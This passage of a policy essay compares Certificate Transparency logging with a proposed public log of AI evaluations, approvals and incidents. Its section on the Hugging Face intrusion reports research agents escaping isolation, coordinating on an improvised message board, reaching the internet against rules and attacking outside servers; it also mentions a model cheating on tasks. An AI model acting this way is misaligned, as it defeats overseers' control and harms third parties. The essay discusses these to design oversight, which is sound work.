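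Vendors also expect a log to accept certificates from every CA they trust. Several log operators are CAs themselves, and without this rule one of them could reject a competitor's certificates. Vendors and operators discuss the details on a public mailing list, where operators can evidently influence the rules but vendors make the final decisions. In October 2025, Rob Stradling of Sectigo, a CA that runs logs, pointed out to Ben Wilson that Mozilla's wording would apply even to logs that no longer took new entries. Ten minutes later, Wilson agreed to fix it. A Google representative then settled a related question by stating that logs have to keep adding newly trusted CAs after admission.

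When a log fails, a vendor retires it from a stated time. Apple did this to a DigiCert log in May 2020, after DigiCert announced that someone might have compromised the log's signing key. Apple still counted the log's earlier SCTs if a certificate also carried one from a log in good standing. That condition matters because a thief with the signing key could backdate an SCT to before the retirement.

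Until April 2022, Google also required every certificate to have an SCT from one of its own logs. Ristić attributes this to the small number of log operators in the early days. The rule gave Chrome one log that Google could be sure was honest, but it made every public CA dependent on Google's servers. Google dropped the rule a year after SCT auditing began, because it could now check other operators' promises directly. In October 2025, Acer's closing slide thanked eight organisations that run logs, including Google.

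### Static logs

There are still few log operators, partly because logs became expensive to run. Aas reports that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, the year of the first standard. Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Each held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and a test log failed when it reached the database's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors could overload a log by trying to read all of it, so operators limited how fast monitors could read, which delayed the discovery of bad certificates.

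Valsorda proposed a cheaper design in 2023. A static log publishes its tree as ordinary files, called tiles, that each contain 256 hashes or certificates. A finished tile never changes, so any web server or cloud storage service can serve copies without calculating anything. Static logs can also remove most of the delay between promising to include a certificate and including it. The log holds each submission briefly, adds a batch to the tree, and only then returns the SCTs, which state each entry's position. The CA waits slightly longer, but the log has no later deadline to miss. The format doesn't strictly require operators to publish the files before returning the SCT, so Google and Apple cap the merge delay for static logs at one minute.

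Google introduced static logs as carefully as it had introduced logging itself. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept SCTs from these logs from March 2025 if the certificate also had one from a log of the older type. This condition protected websites from bugs in the new software and gave monitors time to adapt to the new format before any certificates appeared only in static logs. By November, three operators had static logs on Chrome's list, and in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the condition. He estimated that certificates relying only on static logs would not work in every copy of Chrome until mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Google's policy no longer includes the condition. Let's Encrypt shut down its older logs in February 2026, according to Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate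 management software.

### The June 2026 duty

Until recently, a CA could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking any Chrome rule, although Chrome would refuse the certificate. Some customers asked their CA for one anyway, for example to keep the name of an internal server out of a public log, and configured their own computers to accept it.

From 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires the CAs that Chrome trusts to submit every precertificate for a website to at least one log that Chrome recognises before they issue the corresponding certificate. The policy had previously only recommended logging precertificates within 24 hours of issuance. It still only recommends logging final certificates.

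DigiCert's *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs* tells customers that they can no longer opt out as of 1 June 2026, and gives Google's policy as the reason. It says that Google requires CAs to log both precertificates and final certificates, but Google doesn't require them to log the final ones. Google's policy also doesn't mention opt-outs. Read literally, it doesn't cover a CA that signs an unlogged certificate without first creating a precertificate, because there is no precertificate to log. Google presumably didn't intend that exception, and DigiCert isn't using it, but requiring a logged precertificate for every certificate would remove it.

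The new duty also seems to conflict with Google's separate policy on SCTs, under which issuing a certificate without enough of them is still not a violation. The two are compatible if the duty covers only submission to a log and the policy covers the SCTs supplied with the certificate. A CA that submits a precertificate to one log but leaves the SCTs out of the certificate has met its duty, though Chrome will still refuse the certificate.

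The duty matters mainly for software that doesn't check SCTs. An up-to-date Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate from a trusted CA, but an outdated browser or another program that trusts the same CA could still accept it. When Chrome began enforcement in 2018, the Chromium project left the check off by default in other products built from its code, because their makers might not update them quickly enough.

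A breach now has consequences for the CA as well as its customer. Google treats any failure to follow the policy as an incident that the CA must report publicly, and it can restrict or remove the CA as a result. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt filed a public incident report saying it had forgotten to include a statement of adherence in its own policy document. This was a different requirement with the same June deadline.

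### Why CAs log almost everything

CT logs were nearly complete long before June 2026, because an unlogged certificate is useless to almost anyone who would want one. A bank that buys one has a website its customers can't open. A thief who obtains one can't use it against an up-to-date browser. The CA that issued it has to replace it, probably for an angry customer. This works even if none of them cares about transparency, and no inspector has to search the CA's files for missing entries. To get the same effect, an AI safety log would need someone able to refuse a model that comes without its records.

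This arrangement gives a few browser vendors a lot of power. Google writes Chrome's rules, keeps a list of logs that Firefox also uses, runs logs of its own and monitors everybody else's. Its policy allows it to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Apple can also retire a log at its discretion. A CA or log operator that disagrees can argue on the mailing list, but neither policy provides for an appeal outside the company.

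Google didn't wait for all its rivals to agree before it made logging compulsory, although people often argue that it needed their agreement. Chrome was enforcing the general rule more than six years before Firefox joined, and by then CAs had long since changed how they worked. Chrome had enough users that no CA could afford to sell certificates it rejected. Other browsers still had some influence. Google delayed its deadline partly for their sake, Apple went on to write its own rules, and Mozilla reserves the right to disqualify logs that Google accepts.

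A public website has to work in every major browser, so a CA has to satisfy the strictest browser vendor. When Clint Wilson announced in February 2021 that Apple would require an extra SCT, CAs had about ten weeks to comply, regardless of what Google and Mozilla required.

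## What a log of AI evaluations and approvals would record

A certificate log needs essentially one kind of entry, but a decision to release an AI model depends on events spread over weeks or months. An AI safety log would therefore need several kinds of entry that refer to each other.

Much of the material should exist already. Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and to keep track of key decisions about risk, in case the EU's AI Office asks for this material. They don't have to gather the decisions in one place until it does, so a company could assemble its account after something has gone wrong. A log would require the company to commit to a record of each step at the time.

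### Eight kinds of record

| Record type | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Framework version | Version number, hash of the full text, changes and reasons for them, required tests, thresholds, roles that may approve |
| Model version | Name, hash of the weights, earlier version it came from, stage of training |
| Planned evaluation | Test, model version, attempts per task, tools, computing budget, scoring rule, due date |
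| Completed run | Plan it belongs to, model version, start and end times, settings, result, departures from the plan |
| Threshold decision | Framework version, runs considered, conclusion, reasons, role responsible |
| Approval | Action approved, model version, runs and decisions relied on, conditions, role responsible |
| Deployment | Approval it relies on, model version, who gets access, safeguards in place |
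| Incident | Model version, run or deployment involved, dates, harm, response, whether the activity continued |

The developer would sign every record and state when the event happened, and the log would add the time of entry. Only the time of entry is reliable, because a developer could log a run on 30 March and date it 3 March. To correct a mistake, the developer would add a new record that points to the old one, and the old one would stay in the log.

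A few rules would link the records. Each plan has to lead to a completed run or a logged cancellation by its due date. An approval has to come from a role the framework names. It covers only the model version it identifies, and a deployment has to match its approval.

The log needs separate entries for the framework because companies rewrite their frameworks, and a decision can only be judged against the version in force when it was made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%. Some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation if the company doesn't publish a list of changes. The EU code requires such a list,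 with a version number and date, for every update.

Logging a vague framework won't make it precise. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", and steps as serious as pausing development that companies only "may consider". Deciding whether a result is "severe" takes more judgement than comparing a score of 42 with a threshold of 50, so the log entry for a threshold decision has to record who made that judgement and why.

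A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. A hash of the weights identifies one version exactly without revealing anything useful about it. The EU code's documentation template, reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, already includes fields for a unique model identifier and evidence of authenticity. But customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights, so only someone with access inside the company can confirm that the logged hash belongs to the model those customers are using. Converting the weights to a more compact format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost identically.

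The same model weights can behave very differently depending on the setup they run in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. A run record that identified only the weights would leave out most of what determined the result.

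Developers already publish some of these settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reporting with the EU code, mentions flexible limits on how much text a model can process in hacking tests, and "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A log would require every developer to report the same fields for every run.

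### A fictional log

Alder, an invented company, has trained a model called Heron 1. All dates are in 2027, and each hash is shortened to its first four characters.

| Entry | Date | Record | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Framework version | Version 3. Alder must run a hacking test and a biology test before release. A model that solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks in either test needs extra safeguards. Only the safety committee can approve a release. |
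| 2 | 8 March | Model version | Heron 1, weights 7c1e, training complete. |
| 3 | 9 March | Planned evaluation | Hacking test on weights 7c1e. 100 tasks, five attempts each, cheating counts as failure. Due 22 March. |
| 4 | 9 March | Planned evaluation | Biology test on weights 7c1e. 100 tasks, five attempts each, cheating counts as failure. Due 22 March. |
| 5 | 16 March | Completed run | Hacking test planned in entry 3, weights 7c1e, five attempts per task. Heron 1 solved 42 of 100. No departures from the plan. |
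| 6 | 18 March | Threshold decision | Under framework version 3, the result in entry 5 is below the hacking threshold. Signed by the head of safety testing. |
| 7 | 24 March | Approval | Public release of Heron 1, weights 7c1e, on the basis of entries 5 and 6. Signed by the safety committee. |
| 8 | 29 March | Deployment | Public release of Heron 1, weights d09b, under entry 7. |

A simple program could find two faults in the log, and the check is in a later section. The program could not determine whether Alder obtained any scores besides 42.

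### Choosing the best of ten runs

An evaluation, unlike a certificate, is still useful to the developer if it isn't logged. The developer can also choose which result to log. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is usually more convenient for the developer, because a high one may require expensive safeguards or delay the release.

Suppose Heron 1 has a 55% chance of solving each hacking task, and success on one task doesn't affect the others. A single run would then fall below the threshold of 50 about 13% of the time. If Alder runs the test ten times, there is about a 76% chance that at least one run will fall below it. Alder could log only that run, and every field in the entry would be true.

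Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes scores vary less than this. But a developer can change the tools, instructions or computing budget between runs, which makes the scores vary more. It could even convince itself that the high scores came from faulty setups.

### Registering evaluations in advance

A drug company would similarly mislead doctors if it ran several trials and published only the most flattering one. To prevent this, researchers register trials before enrolling patients and state what they will measure. Many journals refuse to publish unregistered trials.

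An AI developer could register each evaluation in the same way, as Alder did in entries 3 and 4. It could no longer quietly drop a registered test, because the plan would stay in the log without a result. Changing the test conditions afterwards would also be harder.

The plan has to include the scoring rule, which can matter more than anything else in it. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Without a registered scoring rule, a developer with the same data could have logged whichever estimate it preferred.

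Registration could also help reveal when a company withdraws from an outside assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its non-public information. If the companies had logged the assessment at the start, readers would have noticed any withdrawal.

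The main weakness of registration is that a developer can run a test in secret before registering a plan for it. This is hard to do with a clinical trial, which involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients. But Alder could run its hacking test overnight on its own computers, see the score, adjust the setup, and the next morning register a plan it already knew would succeed. Someone reading the log couldn't tell that plan from an honest one.

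Registering every test isn't practical either, because engineers test models constantly during training. The EU code separates quick, often automated evaluations from the full risk assessment that precedes a release. A log could require advance plans only for tests that an approval will rely on, and periodic totals for the rest. But this would give a developer an incentive to label its first few hacking tests as quick checks. The log could require a registered repeat of any quick check that crosses a threshold, but only the developer would know when a check had crossed it.

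### Citing the runs behind an approval

The log's rules could also require whoever approves a model to cite the runs behind the decision. In Alder's log, the safety committee cited entry 5, so a reader can look up which version the company tested, how many attempts the model had and what it scored. Readers of an ordinary system card often can't do this. Citations also stop a company from claiming later that it based its decision on a more flattering test.

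However, the committee can cite only the runs it knows about. If the testing team showed it one result out of ten, the committee would unknowingly sign a misleading approval. A stronger rule would require the head of testing to sign a statement of how many times the company ran each required test on that model version or a close predecessor, including failed and abandoned runs. To hide the other nine runs, the head of testing would then have to sign a false statement. Some people who would leave out a result would hesitate to do that, but others would argue that the nine runs were only practice and didn't count.

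An exact count of test runs would be most useful to an auditor with access to the company's computers. If the head of testing signed for one run but the computers had started ten, the auditor could ask about the discrepancy.

### Signed statements of coverage

As a third remedy, the company could regularly state what its log is supposed to contain. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft technical specification with no official standing, proposes a signed statement of this kind for registers of AI systems, preferably issued at least once a quarter. The statement gives the register's scope, the method for finding systems that belong in it, the known gaps, the number of systems registered and the role of whoever makes the claim.

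Alder's version might claim that the log includes every hacking and biology test on any model above a certain size from January to March. It might add that staff searched the records of the company's main computing cluster, but not those of a contractor that also ran tests. A reader would know not to rely on the log for the contractor's work. If a tenth run turned up on the main cluster, Alder's own claim would be false.

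Reilly acknowledges that such a statement doesn't detect omissions. A company can define the scope narrowly, search badly or lie. The draft advises readers to compare a register with independent evidence, such as spending on suppliers, and to treat it as weak evidence of completeness if the company relied only on declarations from its own staff. For evaluations, the equivalent evidence would be computing records, cloud bills and invoices from outside testers. The public can't see most of these, so this check also depends on an auditor.

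A developer that wanted to hide nine runs under all three rules would have to rehearse in secret, sign a false count and sign a false statement of coverage. This would involve more people, any of whom could later talk to an auditor or a journalist. The rules are still much weaker than the browser check, which works even if everyone at the CA is willing to lie.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

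Models can do harm before public release, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Even a complete record would therefore be of limited use if developers had to make entries only at release, when they already publish system cards.

The main model involved was an internal research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was "never intended for public release". OpenAI was testing how well the model could exploit software flaws, and had reduced its safeguards to measure its full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

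Signs of trouble appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's August account, an agent posted the first message on a message board improvised between agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the board. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

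In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Axios reports that the intrusion affected 41 production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day.

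A log that required entries only at release would have contained nothing about this model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. If the log had required entries earlier, it might have included a model version from May, a planned evaluation with reduced safeguards, an incident in late June and the decision to continue, and an approval to restart testing in July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and those decisions belong in a log as much as product approvals do.

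These entries might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and staff can't log an incident they don't recognise. It also says its existing system for monitoring the agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests, and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been. Turning it on would probably have helped more than any public log. A log might still have helped a little earlier, if it had required somebody to write down why an evaluation should continue after agents had escaped its restrictions.

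Reporting deadlines for serious incidents wouldn't have revealed the early signs either. The EU code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July. An AI safety log would also need to cover near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't, even if they harm nobody outside the company.

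The log should also record the scope of the later investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the main attack but not the warnings in May and June. OpenAI disclosed those warnings in its own report but didn't ask independent reviewers to assess them.

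### When to require an entry

The Hugging Face case was unusually dramatic, but developers routinely use models internally before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage by itself. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* adds that highly capable models could give their developers immense power, and that the public has a right to know what is being built.

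Tying logging to release would also encourage bad records. Launches are already rushed, and if paperwork holds one up, the people responsible for safety will be under pressure to finish the paperwork quickly. They might keep better records on a schedule that didn't depend on the launch date.

One alternative is to require entries at training milestones, such as each time a developer has used a certain amount of computing power. The EU code lets developers base their quick evaluations on training compute, stages of development or the tools a model can use, among other things. Milestones come early enough to catch a problem like the first message on 12 May, but they are difficult to choose. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers need methods for deciding which training runs deserve more extensive evaluation. A model can also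 become more capable without further training if it gets better tools or more time to work on a problem, so a rule based only on training compute would miss some dangerous changes.

Internal use is a better guide to when a model can cause harm. Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code already require reports on the risks of internal use. But a company might say that a model still in testing isn't in use, and OpenAI's prototype was in testing when it attacked Hugging Face. It would be better to require the report as soon as a model can run code or use other tools, whatever the company calls the activity.

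Reporting at fixed intervals avoids arguments about definitions. METR designed its risk report to assess whole companies periodically, regardless of what they are releasing. The first assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR tentatively plans another for late in the year. The Hugging Face episode, from the first message to the disclosure, fell between the first assessment and the planned one. The EU code's six-monthly updates would also have missed it, because they apply only to a developer's most capable models on the market. Quarterly reports would have been somewhat better, but the agents went from their first message to Hugging Face's servers in about 60 days.

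The best arrangement is probably for a developer to log a model version at a training milestone or when the model first gets tools, whichever comes first. The developer would also log test plans before the tests begin, approvals before the actions they permit, and incidents within days, and would sign a statement of coverage every quarter. Companies will object that this reveals unreleased products to competitors. They could log a hash first and publish some of the details later, although hiding too much would make the entries useless.

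Public release would still be an important checkpoint, because it is the only event in this list that outsiders can reliably see. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed in May that an entry for its prototype was missing. Once a company puts a model on sale, anyone can look for its entries, and a customer or regulator can ask about them if they are missing.

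## Who reads certificate logs, and what they caught and missed

Nearly every web certificate is logged because browsers require it. A forged certificate can still go unnoticed in a log for years, so CT also depends on people who read the entries.

### Two jobs called monitoring

Some readers, including Google's engineers and Ayer, check that a log works correctly. They don't need to know who ordered a certificate, because they can check the log's proofs without that information.

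The other job is to look for certificates that shouldn't exist, and proofs don't help with that. If an intruder gets a CA to sign a forged certificate for a bank and then logs it, the log will supply a valid inclusion proof, just as it would for the bank's real certificate. Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the monitor's customer knows.

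Reading a log still relies on checking the log itself, since nobody can find an entry that a log has hidden. Treitz used automated proof software to test whether the evidence CT produces always identifies whoever was responsible for a successful forgery. With ordinary CT, it does so only if the log is honest. Adding Google's SCT auditing removed that condition, but adding gossip did not.

### Why domain owners are the natural readers

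A domain owner knows which certificates it ordered, whereas a browser vendor that sees a new certificate for a bakery in Lyon can't tell whether the baker wanted it. No central inspector could gather that knowledge for every site on the web. The owner also has a reason to check the logs, because it will suffer if somebody impersonates its site, and it can ignore every entry that doesn't contain one of its own names.

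The Hacker News (2016) reported that Facebook's monitoring service immediately detected duplicate certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued for several fb.com subdomains earlier that year.

The Facebook case also shows why an unfamiliar certificate isn't always forged. Outside companies hosted some of Facebook's sites. WordPress VIP, for example, ran the one for Facebook Live. A contractor like that could order a certificate for legitimate reasons without telling Facebook's security team.

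Other suppliers also order certificates that a domain owner may not recognize. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), Cloudflare requests two certificates for each customer, one to use and one as a backup for emergencies such as a stolen key. The customer may find both in the logs without having asked for either. An owner needs to know what its suppliers order as well as what it orders itself, or it will get many false alarms and may start to ignore them.

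Outsiders are in a worse position than a domain's owner, because they can see that a certificate looks suspicious but not whether the owner requested it. In late 2024, a Brazilian CA issued a certificate for google.com. *Microsoft-Trusted ICP-Brasil Certificate for google.com* (2024), a blog post dated 2 December, quotes Ayer's warning that the certificate could be used to intercept traffic to Google from Microsoft's Edge browser and other Windows programs. But Ayer called it only "presumably-unauthorized". Participants in a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker noticed that it named Google Pay Brasil, a real company affiliated with Google, which left open the possibility that Google had requested it.

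### Services that read the logs for owners

Most domain owners can't realistically read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that in 2018 an owner who wanted to catch every certificate Chrome would accept had to download about 28 gigabytes a day, even after skipping every log they safely could. The logs together were then gaining about 6 million records a day. By 2022 they were gaining about 15 million, according to Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*.

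Third-party services monitor the logs for many domain owners at once, so each owner doesn't have to do it alone. A service downloads new entries from the logs, extracts the domain names and builds an index. Some services let anyone search the index. Others alert customers when a new certificate appears for their domain, and the customers then have to decide whether it is legitimate.

The best-known search site is crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo provides for free. It opened in September 2015, according to a timeline on the Certificate Transparency project's website. Ayer's Cert Spotter offers searches and alerts, and Cloudflare sends alerts to its customers. Facebook turned its in-house monitor into a public tool in December 2016. eWEEK noted at the time that Facebook ran no log of its own and only read other organisations' logs.

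Sun and colleagues counted 12 such services, including ones from DigiCert and Entrust, which were both CAs. A CA has a commercial reason to be interested in its competitors' mistakes, and once it has built an index for its customers, it can look up a rival's certificates with almost no extra work.

### What researchers and browser staff found

People who don't own a domain can find some faults in its certificates if they have other relevant knowledge. In November 2024 the security researcher Hanno Böck reported a DigiCert certificate for a demonstration site that used a test key from the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Anybody could download that key and impersonate the site. In *Certificate with compromised key / \*.digicert-demo.com*, Böck (2024) linked to the certificate's entry on crt.sh and said that DigiCert revoked it quickly after his report. An ordinary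 check for unrequested certificates might have found nothing wrong, because DigiCert owned the domain, but Böck knew which keys were public.

A browser maker can be both a reader of the logs and a victim of a wrongly issued certificate. In October 2015, after Symantec had admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Google found several other questionable certificates. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that this took "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Google gave its findings to other browser and operating-system vendors on 6 October so that they could check them independently. Google had a reason to look, since the affair had begun with an unauthorised certificate for google.com.

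Monitor operators find technical mistakes too. Ayer's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes CAs that relied on new logs before both Chrome and Apple were ready to accept them. Certificates could last up to 398 days, so from 29 November 2025 CAs needed logs that covered 2027, and some of those logs weren't ready. The CAs could have avoided the problem by comparing two public lists.

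Other faults break a general rule that software can test, so a reader can find them without inside knowledge. Mozilla's *NETLOCK*, a public incident report, records that on 3 April 2024 somebody told the CA NETLOCK that one of its certificates failed an automatic check available through crt.sh. NETLOCK then found that three of its issuing units had made the same mistake.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

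Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Millions of devices use the service to look up websites, and an impostor could see those requests and send back false answers.

Fina said it had made the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong IP address. They named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and included domains such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered. Even a casual reader of the logs could have guessed that something was wrong.

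Fina issued the first of the 12 certificates on 18 February 2024. The first public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. By then, Fina had revoked nine of the certificates, five of them within about half an hour of issue. The other three were still valid, and the oldest was 100 days old.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) is unusually frank about why the company didn't notice. Cloudflare runs CT logs and warns its customers about suspicious certificates, but it failed to monitor its own address properly:

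- Its alert system didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses, as opposed to domain names.
- It hadn't built good enough filters for its own alerts. Cloudflare manages so many names and certificates that its staff couldn't keep up with reviewing them by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare also mishandled the first direct warnings. Its staff misclassified a report about the certificates sent through its programme for security flaws on 2 September, and a second report early the next day. The right people saw a warning only when someone posted to a public mailing list later on 3 September, and they replied 34 minutes later. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to Mozilla's security list the same day, described the case and included serial numbers and links to the three live certificates.

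Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft within about an hour and a half of the mailing-list message. Microsoft said that evening that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Cloudflare's investigators searched the records with crt.sh, a free service run by another company.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept the traffic and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Firefox did not by default. Fina said the keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim.

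The discovery was also partly luck, because Fina happened to log these certificates. Most DNS software doesn't check for evidence of logging, so an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against it. Cloudflare promised to improve its alerts for its own names and addresses, change how it sorts incoming reports, and add IP-address certificates to its public search tool. It also said it was working on bringing CT to DNS software, which would make future discoveries depend less on whether a CA chooses to log its certificates.

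Once people started looking at Fina, they found more problems. By the evening of 4 September, according to the discussion under Zhang's report, others had identified an apparently unauthorised certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address registered to Oracle, and certificates for private network addresses and for domain names with spaces in them. One participant said it would take a while to list all of Fina's mistakes. These certificates had been just as easy to find before the scandal, but few people had a reason to examine a small CA that most browsers didn't trust.

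### How much the monitoring services miss

A careful owner can also miss a forged certificate if its monitoring service doesn't show it. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2018 and January 2019 by searching five services for certificates belonging to 6,000 websites, which included the 1,000 most popular sites and 5,000 others from the top million.

There is no official list of every valid certificate for a site, so they pooled the results from all five services and counted a certificate as missing from one service if another returned it. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the services missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the pooled certificates. The services did much better on less popular sites, which have fewer certificates. The real gaps could be larger, because this comparison can't detect certificates that all five services missed.

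They also tested the services with 102 certificates they had obtained for subdomains they controlled, so they knew which certificates each service should return. Four of the services returned them all within eight hours of logging. Facebook's was still missing 21 several weeks later.

Ayer thinks the main results are wrong, at least for Cert Spotter. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a CT mailing list what anyone had done about the problem, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He added that some "missing" certificates came from CAs that browsers didn't trust, and that others were precertificates, which Cert Spotter omits on purpose because it returns the final certificate instead. He said he had explained this in six emails, and that the researchers couldn't produce any certificate that met the browsers' CT rules and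 was actually missing.

Ayer sells Cert Spotter, but the numbers fit his explanation fairly well. The service supposedly missed 47.1% of certificates for the most popular sites, where results run to many pages, and only 0.9% for the least popular group. But his reply doesn't explain the other services' failures or address the test with 102 known certificates.

Sun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, searched six services every day for 52 days in early 2020. They used about 4,000 sites and pooled the results in a similar way. Repeating the searches let them distinguish certificates that turned up late from those that never did. The first two columns of figures below come from the earlier study and the last two from the later one.

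| Search service | Missing, 1,000 most popular sites (2018) | Missing, sites ranked 500,001 to 1,000,000 (2019) | Missing at some point in 52 days (2020) | Missing throughout (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Cert Spotter | 47.1% | 0.9% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
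| Entrust | not tested | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The last column should worry a domain owner most, but crt.sh and Cert Spotter do well on it. Most of Cert Spotter's temporary gaps came from searches that ended in an error message, so the user at least knew to try again. Facebook's service lost certificates when it split long results into pages, and Entrust returned no more than 5,000 certificates per search.

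Some of the 14 faults would have helped an attacker. Browsers ignore capital letters in domain names, but Entrust's search didn't. A forged certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would have worked in a browser, but a Facebook employee searching Entrust for the usual spelling wouldn't have found it.

After the researchers reported the paging problem, Facebook fixed it but introduced another fault by limiting each search to the 10,000 oldest results. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates.

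Monitors also showed some certificates late. Nearly all of these appeared on Google's service and Cert Spotter within two days, and on crt.sh within six, but Entrust often took weeks. Even two days is too long if an attacker needs a forged certificate for only an afternoon.

These figures are old, and Google has since closed its search service. Both studies tested searches, but many domain owners rely on alerts, which could be better or worse. It makes sense to use more than one service. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that compared all six in less than three minutes per domain.

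### What publication achieves on its own

Hicks warns against assuming that published information will lead to accountability. He cites research on English local authorities, which had to publish datasets after the government abolished their formal audits. The data came with little explanation, most citizens had neither the time nor the training to examine it, and accountability got weaker. He adds that publication can still help in countries where the official auditors are corrupt.

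CT has worked better than that because many of its readers have an unusually easy task. A domain owner only has to recognise its own certificates, not judge whether a CA is well run, and it has good reason to care if one of them is false. It still needs working alerts, though. Facebook had them and caught its unexpected certificates at once. Cloudflare knew its own certificates just as well and had at least as much expertise, but it had left some of its alerts off and learned of the Fina certificates from outsiders.

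## Who would read a public log of AI safety records

Once the right people at Cloudflare saw the Fina certificates, they knew Cloudflare hadn't ordered them. Nobody outside an AI developer could judge a log of evaluation runs so easily. If Alder ran its hacking test ten times and logged one run, an outsider would see an ordinary entry and have no reason to suspect that nine others were missing.

A domain owner knows which certificates should exist, has a strong motive to check the log, needs hardly any skill to do so and can skip most entries. The table roughly rates how readers of an AI safety log would compare on these four points.

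| Reader | Knows which entries should exist | Motive to look | Skill to judge them | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain owner (in CT) | Yes | Strong | Needs little | Yes |
| Employees | Yes, for their own work | Mixed, since their jobs are at risk | High | Yes |
| Contracted evaluators | Yes, for their own tests | Mixed, since they want more contracts | High | Yes |
| Government institutes | Yes, for models they test | Fairly strong | High | Fairly |
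| Rival developers | Very little | Strong | High | No |
| Enterprise customers | Only for the model they use | Moderate | Varies | Yes |
| Insurers | Only what the developer tells them | Strong if they cover AI losses | Can hire it | Yes |
| Journalists and watchdogs | Only what published rules require | Strong | Varies | No |
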